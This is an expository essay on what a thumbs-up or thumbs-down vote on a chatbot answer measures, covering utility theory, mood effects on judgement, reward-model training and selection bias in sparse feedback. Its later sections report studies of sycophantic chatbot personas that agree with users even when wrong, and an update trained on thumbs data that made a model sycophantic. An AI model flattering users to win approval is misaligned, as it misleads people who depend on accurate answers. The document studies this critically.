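# What a thumbs rating on a single chatbot answer measures

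## The thumbs button and the kinds of utility it could record

A thumbs rating is an up or down vote that a user may give on one chatbot answer, usually right after reading it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer the two buttons. Developers count the votes to compare versions of a model, and some also train models on them. Both uses treat a thumbs up as the mark of a good answer, but developers can't tell from the vote why the user gave it. The user may be reporting how the answer felt to read, making a choice, in the economist's sense, that reveals what they want more of, or guessing whether the answer will work. They may also have had no settled opinion and pressed a button anyway.

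### What happens when a user presses

Google's Gemini app puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each response. After clicking one, a signed-in user can pick a reason, write a comment or include files from earlier in the chat, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. These additions are optional, so a user may submit only an up or down rating of one response.

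A thumbs rating sends the company much more than the vote. Google attaches the conversation, including uploaded files and any personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. Trained staff review the feedback, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback for purposes that include research, studying user behaviour and training. OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training when a user rates an answer, even if that user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

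A developer can see what the user asked and what the model answered, but usually not what the user did next, unless the user came back to the same chat and mentioned it. OpenAI offers organisations a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page where developers try out models. The button lets the user share the conversation only up to the point of the rating.

The early timing is deliberate. Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, recommended thumbs buttons for single turns as well as whole dialogues, because a vote during the conversation does not depend on the user's memory of it afterwards. But the steps Google lists include no deadline, so a user can press the same button immediately or an hour later, after trying the advice.

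### One answer or two

A thumbs rating is a single-response rating, in which the user judges one answer on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Google AI Studio, a site for developers, uses both formats. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, the company stores the rating when a user gives a thumb, and for a side-by-side vote it also stores all the responses shown, so that it knows what the user chose between. A thumbs voter has to supply their own point of comparison, perhaps an earlier answer or a vague idea of what a chatbot should be able to do, and this is not recorded.

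Many developers prefer pairs for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers scored single responses from 1 to 5 and rarely changed their score within a session. A model given the text, mouse movements and gaze tracks explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores. The workers then compared each response with the previous one, and 70% of the judgements favoured the current response, which suggests that comparison with a remembered answer introduces its own bias. These workers used a five-point scale as part of a task, whereas a thumbs voter has two levels and decides when to vote. Differences in personal leniency probably affect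 both kinds of rating, so one user's thumbs-up may express no more approval than another user's silence.

Pairwise comparisons also have drawbacks. They require two answers to the same prompt, while users can give a thumbs rating to whatever single answer they got, a practical advantage that *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) points out. A pairwise comparison also always yields a winner, even when both answers are wrong.

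### How presses become a reward model

A reward model predicts how people will judge an answer. Developers build one because a chatbot writes too many answers during training for people to judge each one.

To train a network on thumbs ratings, a developer gathers conversations, labels each answer 1 if it received a thumbs-up and 0 if it did not, and trains the network to predict the probability *p* of a thumbs-up from the conversation and the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that Meta used for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The penalty for each example is −log *p* if the user pressed thumbs-up and −log(1 − *p*) if not, regardless of the user's reason. A prediction of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 when the user pressed thumbs-up and 2.30 when the user did not. The average penalty is lowest when predictions match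 frequencies, so if 70 of 100 answers that the network does not distinguish received a thumbs-up, its best output for all of them is 0.7.

Developers differ over which answers they label 0. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users of an earlier Meta chatbot. A 0 there meant a thumbs-down, so the model's output was the chance that a vote, once cast, would be favourable. Nie and colleagues gave a 0 to every answer without a thumbs-up, including those that drew no reaction, and trained a separate model to predict thumbs-down. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a similar signal, the heart reaction in Meta's assistant, and gave a 0 to every answer without a heart. Since most answers get no reaction, they raised the share of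 hearts to 10% of their million training examples. A model trained on that mixture can rank answers by their appeal, but its raw output will overstate the true chance of a heart.

Such models predict behaviour well in aggregate. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. Meta could therefore forecast which version would get more hearts without knowing what a heart meant to users.

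Reward models trained on pairs of answers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. A thumbs model does have a fixed scale, but that scale measures how often people press the button.

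The developer uses the reward model to score the chatbot's answers to many prompts, then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process and reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. OpenAI also looks at thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, when it tests a candidate model on a small group of users. Some newer methods, including KTO and BCO, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on answers rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

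Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that each person has a preference about an answer and that the rating task captures it. Even if both assumptions hold, the preference could concern the pleasure of reading, the result the user hopes for, or something else. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on utility offers the vocabulary for separating these.

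### Five meanings of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, it meant pleasure and pain. In modern economics, it means the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which economists infer from people's choices. The paper illustrates the difference with an imagined patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Every morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal *decision utility*, even though the one that shocks has lower utility in Bentham's sense.

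In Bentham's sense of utility, the smallest unit is *momentary affect*, how good or bad a person feels at one instant. Kahneman and his co-authors call this "instant utility". In the experiments they review, people reported it by moving a slider during a film or rating their pain every minute during a medical procedure. *Experienced utility* is the good and bad feeling of a whole episode, added up over its moments, which they call "total utility". Adding it up this way assumes that a neutral stretch changes nothing, that an improvement at any moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. Given these assumptions and a technical condition of continuity, the integral ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t* ranks episodes by total utility, where *u*(*t*) is the feeling at time *t* and *v* is a nondecreasing function that is zero at the neutral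 point.

*Remembered utility* is a person's later overall evaluation of a past episode, and it does not follow the integral. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial involved more total discomfort, yet 69% chose to repeat it over the shorter one. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a rule they found in several settings, that remembered utility is roughly the average of the worst moment and the last one, and duration has almost no effect.

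Finally, *predicted utility* is a person's forecast of how good an outcome will be for them. People can be poor at forecasting even simple pleasures. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people how their liking for a food or a short piece of music would change over a week of daily exposure. Most expected to like it less, including people who came to like it more, and the predicted changes had little or no correlation with the actual ones.

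The kinds of utility can differ even for an ordinary holiday. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 students who forecast their enjoyment two weeks before a trip, reported it on a pocket computer seven times a day during the trip, and recalled it in the weeks after. The students predicted and remembered more good feeling and more bad feeling than they reported during the trip, and left out the dull stretches in between. When the researchers asked whether they would take the same trip again, only their memory of the trip directly predicted the answer. The sample was small, and the question is an imperfect measure of decision utility because students only stated a wish and did not have to book anything. Still, a single rating of the trip would have depended on when the researchers asked for it and what they asked about.

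In Kahneman and colleagues' scheme, feeling is the right standard only where a separate value judgement makes it so. That judgement is easy to accept for a joke or an idle chat with a bot. But someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a repair usually wants the result to be right, and whether it is right is a further quantity, separate from any feeling.

### A failing backup script

*Realised usefulness* is how well an answer served the user's purpose once the user had acted on it. This is a fact about the outcome, which the user may misjudge or never learn. Even a hindsight rating, which a person gives after seeing what came of the answer, is only a better-informed judgement of that fact.

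In a small test by Eskenazi and colleagues, a little hindsight often changed the raters' judgement of a reply. Four of the researchers scored replies in 120 dialogue excerpts from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction, first without seeing the user's next turn and then after seeing it. The score fell in 35.0% of cases, rose in 18.6% and stayed the same in 46.3%, and the four agreed with each other more the second time. They were experts reading other people's conversations, some of them between two humans, so the percentages are a poor guide to thumbs ratings. Still, replies tended to look better before the raters saw what the user said next.

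In other cases, what happens after the user reads the answer matters. For example, a user's nightly backup script has stopped working, and the user pastes the error message into a chatbot and asks why. The chatbot might return either of two answers. In answer A, it warmly sympathises, says confidently that the backup program is out of date, and promises that an update will fix the problem. This diagnosis is wrong. In answer B, it curtly tells the user to check each folder in the backup list to see whether the script has permission to read it. The check is tedious, but the advice is right because one folder is locked. The user sees only one of the answers and votes before running anything.

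Suppose A gets a thumbs-up and B a thumbs-down. The four readings describe those votes as follows.

| Reading of the vote | Thumbs-up on A | Thumbs-down on B |
|---|---|---|
| How the answer feels | Relief and reassurance while reading | Irritation at the tone and the chore |
| A choice | The user wants more answers like A, for whatever reason | The user wants fewer answers like B, for whatever reason |
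| A forecast of usefulness | The user expects the update to fix the script | The user expects the check to be a waste of time |
| No settled judgement | The user had no real view of A, and its friendly tone tipped the press | The user had no real view of B, and might have pressed up on another day |

For some users, the readings predict different votes. Imagine someone who has repaired many scripts, finds B rude, and recognises that the check it suggests is the one most likely to find the fault. If the button records feeling, this person presses thumbs down on B. If it records a forecast, they press thumbs up. If it records a choice, their vote depends on whether they think it will lead to more blunt answers, more correct ones, or nothing. If they have no settled judgement to report, their vote may change with the wording of the question or the time of day.

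None of the votes can record realised usefulness or the experienced utility of the whole episode, because the user votes after reading the answer but before trying it. A takes a pleasant minute to read but is followed by an evening of failed backups, while B's unpleasant minute is followed by a dull check and a working script. A still enters the reward model's training data with a 1 and B with a 0.

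## The rating as a report of how the answer feels

In the backup example, relief at answer A's warm and confident tone would be enough to explain a thumbs-up. Thumbs ratings in general may mostly record how an answer felt to read. Users usually vote just after reading, when the feeling is fresh and the answer's results are unknown, and people often evaluate a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it. If so, a user who gives A a thumbs-up is honestly reporting relief, and a developer who takes the vote as a sign that the diagnosis was correct is mistaken.

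The claim about timing holds for many votes, but an early vote need not be emotional. A programmer who notices that a suggested command would delete the wrong folder can press thumbs down at once because of that fault. A late vote can be emotional too, if the user comes back angry after an evening of failed backups. Timing limits what users can know when they vote, but whether they vote on feeling depends on how people form quick evaluations.

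### Judging by asking "How do I feel about this?"

The best-known evidence comes from *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), in which the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked whether a passing mood changes how people judge their lives. In their first experiment, 61 undergraduates each described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail, which put them in a matching mood. Such a mood might affect the next judgement by bringing similar memories to mind, so that a sad person judges their life by sad memories. Or the person might treat the feeling itself as evidence about how life is going.

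To tell these explanations apart, Schwarz and Clore gave some students another possible reason for their sadness. They ran the experiment in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some students that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed there, told others that the room had made people elated, and told a control group nothing. Students who blamed the room should still have the sad memories, but they should no longer treat the sad feeling as evidence about their lives. Sad students did judge their lives less favourably, but the effect faded when they could blame the room. These students had spent just as long on sad memories as the other sad students, so the feeling seems to explain most of the drop in their judgements.

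In the second experiment, interviewers phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, except when the interviewer began by asking about the weather. In both experiments, having an explanation for their mood changed people's answers only when the mood was bad.

Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, describe people in these studies as implicitly asking themselves "How do I feel about this?" and mistaking the mood they were already in for a reaction to the question. This mistake doesn't require a conscious decision, because people treat whatever comes to mind while they think about something as relevant to it until something makes them doubt the connection.

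Feelings of effort work in a similar way. In one study that Schwarz and Clore describe, people who recalled many examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled only a few. Recalling many was hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that there could not be many such examples. When they could blame the difficulty on a distraction, the result reversed. People also use the ease of taking in new information as a cue. A reader could therefore rate a chatbot answer higher because its prose is smooth, and rate a list of tedious checks lower because it is hard to get through.

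However, a good feeling does not always lead to a good rating, because even a rating based on feeling depends on what the user wanted the answer to do. People who feel happy after a story that was meant to be sad tend to conclude that the story failed. Schwarz and Clore interpret this to mean that people still take the happy feeling as a sign that they enjoyed the story, but judge an enjoyable story to be a poor sad story. Similarly, a user who asks for harsh criticism of a job application and gets compliments may be pleased and still press thumbs down.

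How much a rating reflects feeling probably also depends on the stakes. In the research on recall, people with little motivation to think relied on how easy or hard the task felt, while motivated people relied on what they had remembered. If chatbot users behave similarly, feeling should influence ratings more on casual questions than on questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

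### When the mood effect disappears

People easily misread their moods because they seldom attend to what caused them. Schwarz and Clore point out that a person is *in* a bad mood but angry *about* something in particular, and so is less likely to mistake the anger for a reaction to something else. The anger may affect unrelated judgments more once it has faded into general irritation. A user who is furious with their landlord may therefore rate a recipe much as usual, but rate other answers more harshly an hour later, when only the bad mood remains.

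*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) casts doubt on the weather result. It cites an Australian household survey with 90,000 observations and an American sample of one million, neither of which showed an effect of weather on life satisfaction. The original effect was also suspiciously large at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, when other research puts the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse in it at about 1.5 points. Simonsohn does not conclude that the theory behind the experiment is wrong. The large surveys did not measure mood, and weather may have little effect on most people's moods.

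Experiments that change mood directly have given mixed results. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put most participants in a good or bad mood, yet answers to questions about work, health and personality changed little or not at all. Mood may have affected some items, including job satisfaction, but the researchers ran so many tests that these findings could be due to chance. The possible effect on job satisfaction is relevant because a thumbs rating also expresses an attitude, whereas many of the stable items asked for descriptions.

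Mood can also push a rating the other way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how moods combine with reactions to an object, describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives higher but their own housing lower, apparently because their housing looked worse by comparison with the room. In another study, people rated funny film clips more favourably after an upsetting clip than after a cheerful one. A chatbot answer is more like the housing or the clips than a whole life, so a mediocre answer might get more thumbs-up ratings if it follows an infuriating one.

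A critique on the blog Replication Index objects more generally that experiments manipulating mood show people may use their mood when a researcher has made it prominent, but don't show how people make judgements the rest of the time. Studies of daily life avoid that problem but cannot establish cause. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* found considerable overlap between the feelings and the satisfaction people reported during their daily lives, but a common cause or a habit of answering similar questions alike could also explain it.

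Most of these studies concern incidental feelings, which have nothing to do with the thing a person is judging. If incidental feelings influence thumbs ratings, they add noise, because the same answer gets a different vote on a bad day. The affect reading requires only feelings that the answer itself causes, such as relief at its reassurance or irritation at its tone. These feelings are about the answer, so users who rely on them aren't mistaking their source, and a failure to find weather effects is only weak evidence against their influence. Users therefore plausibly consult them. There is much less support for saying that users "mostly" rather than "often" rely on these feelings, because they can also check the answer's facts, compare it with what they asked for, and notice what is missing.

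### Why one press cannot measure experienced utility

Even if a vote records feeling, it cannot measure experienced utility, which is a sum over the moments of an episode. To compute that sum, a researcher needs to know how the person felt, and how strongly, at each moment or at regular intervals. A thumbs rating gives only one value, up or down, at one time. Two users may both finish an answer mildly pleased and press thumbs up, although one of them spent four minutes confused while reading it.

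Eskenazi and colleagues suggested asking users at every turn how content they were, which would come closer to the record needed for the sum. Thumbs ratings are a poor substitute because most answers receive none, and users give the same thumbs-up whether they are delighted or only faintly approve.

At best, a single rating could capture the user's momentary affect at the instant of voting. It may come close to doing so for a one-line answer, since the user has hardly any earlier moments to forget. A long answer takes a minute or more to read, so a user who rates it as a whole has to remember how the opening paragraphs felt. That rating is a remembered utility, though it covers a much shorter period than the holidays and medical procedures studied in research on memory.

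The rule that memory averages the worst moment and the last one could apply here too. A user might score their irritation from 0 to 10 for each minute spent reading a troubleshooting guide. A short guide takes two minutes, both scored 6. A longer guide starts with the same two minutes and adds two easier ones, scored 4 and 2. Total irritation is 12 for the short guide and 18 for the long one, but the average of the worst and last moments is 6 for the short guide and 4 for the long one. A user who votes from memory would rate the longer guide more favorably, even though it caused more irritation in total.

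The cold-water trials of Kahneman and his co-authors lasted 60 and 90 seconds, about as long as it takes to read a long answer, so remembered discomfort can differ from total discomfort even over that short a time. But those participants were in physical pain and could not skip ahead. Irritation at a text is milder, and readers skim, go back and stop when they have what they need. For thumbs ratings, the peak-end rule is best treated as a prediction to test. If it holds, a friendly closing paragraph should win votes for a tedious answer even if it adds no information.

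### A planning tool that improved essays and lowered ratings

Two experiments from 2026 compare how people rated a chatbot with how well it served them. The first, reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues), tested an interface built at Microsoft Research that makes people plan before the chatbot writes. 297 American knowledge workers, recruited online, each wrote two professional briefs with the help of GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on launching hybrid work for a client.

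For the first brief, the researchers randomly assigned 153 of the workers to the planning interface. After a worker typed a request, a panel asked for the message, the intended reader, the desired outcome and the depth of treatment. A second panel then offered ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief and points to consider. The other 144 workers had the same chat window and editing area without the panels, and everyone wrote the second brief that way.

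Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs on seven criteria from 1 to 4. Their formatting was removed first because headings had influenced the model's scores in an earlier pass. Briefs from the planning group scored 0.089 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.155), or about 0.29 standard deviations. Human raters, who read 107 of the essays with their formatting, found a larger advantage of 0.44 points on the first brief. The model's scores agreed only moderately with the human raters' scores on individual essays, but both were higher on average for the planning group.

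After the first brief, the workers answered the question "How helpful did you find the AI tool?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The planning group's average was 4.40 and the other group's was 4.77. The planning group also felt less in control (3.78 against 4.09) and reported a heavier workload (4.71 against 3.96 on a ten-point scale). One of the five questions behind the workload score asked how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed the workers had been, and the planning group averaged 3.59 on it, against 2.59 for the other group.

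The affect reading would predict this result. The workers had felt the strain of planning but had not seen how their briefs scored, so the strain was what they had to judge by. Kewenig and colleagues compare the result with classroom research in which active learning improved students' results even though the students felt they were learning less. But the result is a difference between group averages, which do not show whether the workers who felt most strained gave the lowest helpfulness ratings.

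The workers' ratings also differ from thumbs ratings. The workers rated a tool after a whole task, because the researchers asked them to, and most of them liked it. An average of 4.40 on this scale requires at least 70% of the group to have chosen 4 or 5, and an average of 4.77 requires at least 88%. If everyone who chose 4 or 5 would have pressed thumbs up, both versions would have received a thumbs up from a large majority, and a developer would have needed many votes to notice that users liked one less.

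### An accurate persona that people rated lower

The planning interface required extra work, whereas Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied how the chatbot treated its users. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of being accurate or offering useful criticism. They used four personas of GPT-5.4-mini, a baseline with no added instructions and three with different standing instructions. The objective persona was to challenge errors, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, and skip unnecessary praise, while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona was to agree even when it had doubts.

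Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through published tests. On a neutral test of general knowledge, the personas scored almost the same, at 53% to 54%. Their scores differed when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective persona still answered 81.9% of the questions correctly, while the hard-sycophantic persona answered 8.7% correctly.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy topics (content moderation on social media, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one randomly assigned persona. After each conversation, they marked on five-point scales how far they agreed that the chatbot had treated their viewpoint respectfully and that they were satisfied. Another 198 people each wrote one email complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from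 one persona, and GPT-5.6-Sol graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had helped.

The table shows respect and satisfaction as differences from the objective persona, adjusted for topic and for the participants' initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with the topic. The accuracy figures come from the tests, the ratings come from the 200 people who discussed policy, and the writing gains come from the 198 who wrote emails.

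| Persona | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Gain from first to final draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People rated the objective persona clearly lower than each of the others on respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the baseline. The final emails did not detectably differ in quality. The estimates are precise enough to rule out large differences, since the interval for the objective persona against the baseline runs from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better. But the emails were short, and 64% of the writers called their English advanced, so there was little room for good feedback to improve the emails.

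The ratings only partly fit the idea that people rate how an answer feels. The two sycophantic personas did not beat the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, as they should have if people simply rewarded validation. One possible reason is that the baseline was already very accommodating. In a test built largely on requests for personal advice, it validated the user in 78% of its responses, against 50% for the objective persona and 94% for each sycophantic one. Beyond some point, more agreement may stop feeling better, or users may notice it and discount it.

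The objective persona may also have unsettled people by making them less confident in their own opinions, which is rarely pleasant even when it is a good outcome of a discussion. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with this persona, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference across all four personas was borderline after correction for the number of tests.

### Whether the low ratings were fair

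A defender of ratings could say that they worked as they should in both experiments, because effort and rudeness are real drawbacks and a good rating should reflect them. The planning group spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief, and the other group spent 16.4. At the study's pay of £20 an hour, the extra time was worth just under £4. Someone could reasonably decide that a tenth of a point on a four-point scale didn't justify the extra time, and call the tool less helpful. Some workers also complained about practical faults, such as having to specify everything at the start and having no way to lock a sentence they wanted to keep.

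This defence is weaker for benefits that came later. On the second brief, without the panels, the planning group again scored higher, by 0.070 points, and took about as long as the others. Among the half of the workers who answered a survey three days later, 65% of the planning group remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group. The workers rated helpfulness before any of this happened, so they may have judged the effort fairly on what they knew and still undervalued the tool.

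Naveed and Fain asked directly about respect, so if the objective persona came across as brusque, a low score was a correct answer. The persona's greater accuracy also had little chance to help in those conversations, because whether a four-day week should become standard is largely a matter of opinion. The email results even support the defence of these low ratings. If the gentler personas lead to equally good emails, a person who prefers them loses nothing that the study could detect. But different people rated the chatbot and wrote the emails, so the study cannot show whether anyone gave a low rating to a persona that had helped them more. And because the instructions changed tone and agreement together, Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people minded the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

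An experiment on single answers could separate these explanations. Researchers could write four answers to the question about the failing backup script, warm or curt in tone and right or wrong in diagnosis, show each user one at random, and ask for a thumbs rating before the user tries anything. If curt answers got lower ratings, users might be voting on feeling, or they might be taking a warm tone as a sign of competence. To help tell which, researchers could follow the method Schwarz and Clore used in 1983 and tell half the users that the test page's flickering background tends to make people irritable. Those users could then blame the background for their irritation, while the tone of the answer stayed the same. A smaller drop in ratings for curt answers in that group would mean that the irritation itself had been lowering the ratings.

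## The rating as a choice

A user who presses thumbs down on answer B may be trying to get fewer answers like it rather than reporting irritation. On this reading, the vote is a choice and gives evidence of decision utility. To infer decision utility from a choice, an economist needs at least two options, a selection between them, and something at stake, because people who gain or lose nothing by a choice have little reason to make it carefully.

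### What the user chooses between

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer can press thumbs up, thumbs down or nothing. A thumbs-up shows only that they would rather approve of the answer than criticise it or move on. It can't show that they prefer it to another answer the chatbot might have written, because they haven't seen one.

The user also has little at stake, since they keep the same answer whichever button they press. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, a test built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, note that rating an answer does almost nothing for the user's task and brings little immediate benefit. They infer that votes are rare but reliable. Users do have little reason to fake a vote, or to think hard about it.

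Users who expect ratings to shape later models may feel that their ratings matter more. For them, pressing thumbs down on B is like voting in an election, because they hope to shift a collective result. But one press among many thousands hardly changes a model, so a user who considered only the personal benefit would rarely bother, and those who do press probably have other reasons.

Users also make choices in these chats that have more consequences for them than a rating. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Feedback by Design* about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Some start a new chat, some try a different model, and some accept a mediocre reply and fix it themselves because that is faster. A user who switches to a rival gives up one chatbot for another and lives with the result, which is much closer than a rating to what economists mean by a choice. However,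 the switch reflects an opinion of the whole chatbot, and the developer can't tell which answer drove the user away.

### Thanks, complaints and lessons

People rate answers for different reasons, and the reason can determine whether the rating is positive or negative. Suppose an experienced programmer gets answer A, enjoys its friendly tone and sees that the diagnosis is wrong. They would press thumbs up to thank the chatbot for its tone, but thumbs down to complain about the mistake or teach the model not to repeat it.

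Teaching the AI seems to be a common motive. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and the most common motive was contributing to the development of AI. The survey probably overstates how common this is, because the researchers recruited partly on forums for AI developers, whose members care more than most people about improving models.

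People also behave differently when they think they are teaching an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In their first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other 103 did.

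They may have been investing in better offers for themselves. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group turned down unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who heard nothing about training.

A later paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports the same shift across five experiments. People who had trained an AI also kept up the new behaviour when they played again, even though they knew their responses no longer trained anything. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them more immediately and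 taught the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected the offers anyway, which suggests that they were following an intuition about fairness rather than a plan.

If thumbs voters act similarly, some of them vote on what they think a chatbot ought to do, regardless of what they enjoyed or wanted at the time. A student might be glad that a chatbot wrote their whole essay and still press thumbs down because they think it should have made them do the work. Some developers might value that vote more than one based on enjoyment, but they would have to know which kind they had received.

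The evidence for this is indirect. Participants in the 2023 experiments were reminded in every round that their response would train an AI, while people who give thumbs ratings usually see no such reminder. Acting fairly also cost participants little, because the researchers paid a bonus of only 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down a $3 offer therefore cost less than a cent on average. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites the later papers as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgements to instil norms in a model. That claim goes further than the experiments, in which participants made decisions about money and did not judge the quality of a text.

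### How few answers get a vote

Users usually don't rate an answer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding chat that Google's own developers use. A random sample of 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations containing 36,000 turns. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of those turns (0.6%), in about 2% of the conversations.

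Ratings are similarly rare in other products. In the logs that Hong and colleagues studied, users pressed dislike 65 times in 40,000 sessions, or about once every 600 sessions. They complained in writing three times as often. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a website where an AI comments on research papers and users can like or dislike each comment. Users liked 1.5% of the comments and disliked 1.0%.

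People have several reasons for not voting. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey cited reasons including lack of time and not knowing about the feature. Poor design also plays a part. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 products and found feedback tools that were hard to locate, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users would get out of them.

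A missing rating is therefore hard to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of the messages users wrote to chatbots, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. But some people Sharma and colleagues interviewed also left when they had given up. An unrated answer may have solved the problem, failed badly, or reached someone who has never noticed the buttons. A developer who labels every unrated answer 0, as Meta did with answers that received no heart, puts all three cases in one category.

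### How selective pressing distorts the share of thumbs-up

Whether a user rates an answer depends on what they thought of it, so the people who vote are not a random sample. If they were, low coverage would do little harm, because a few thousand votes would be enough for a good estimate.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user and 200 do not. Satisfied users press thumbs up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs down 5% of the time. The developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the votes are favourable, although 80% of the users were satisfied.

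Let *q* be the share of satisfied users, *u* the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs up, and *d* the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs down. If nobody presses the button that contradicts their opinion, the share of votes that are thumbs up is *qu* / (*qu* + (1 − *q*)*d*). This share equals *q* only when *u* and *d* are the same, or when everyone is satisfied or nobody is.

The distortion also affects comparisons over time. If the developer improves the chatbot so that it satisfies 900 users instead of 800, the votes become 9 up and 5 down, and the favourable share rises from 44% to 64%. The share moves in the right direction, but it rises by 20 percentage points when satisfaction rose by only 10. If the developer instead redesigns only the page, so that satisfied users press twice as often, the votes become 16 up and 10 down, and the favourable share rises to 62% although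 no answer has improved.

A developer can avoid the second mistake by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot with identical buttons. But the answers can also affect who votes. Satisfied readers may be more inclined to give thanks for a warm reply like answer A by pressing thumbs up. The warmer version would then get a higher share of favourable ratings even if both versions satisfied the same number of people.

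The votes may also overrepresent either satisfied or dissatisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to vote. The Google logs loosely fit that assumption. About 7% of the developers' messages sounded negative and 1% sounded positive, though these were written messages, not thumbs ratings. But on the paper-review site, likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1. Without an independent measure of satisfaction, neither ratio shows whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to give feedback.

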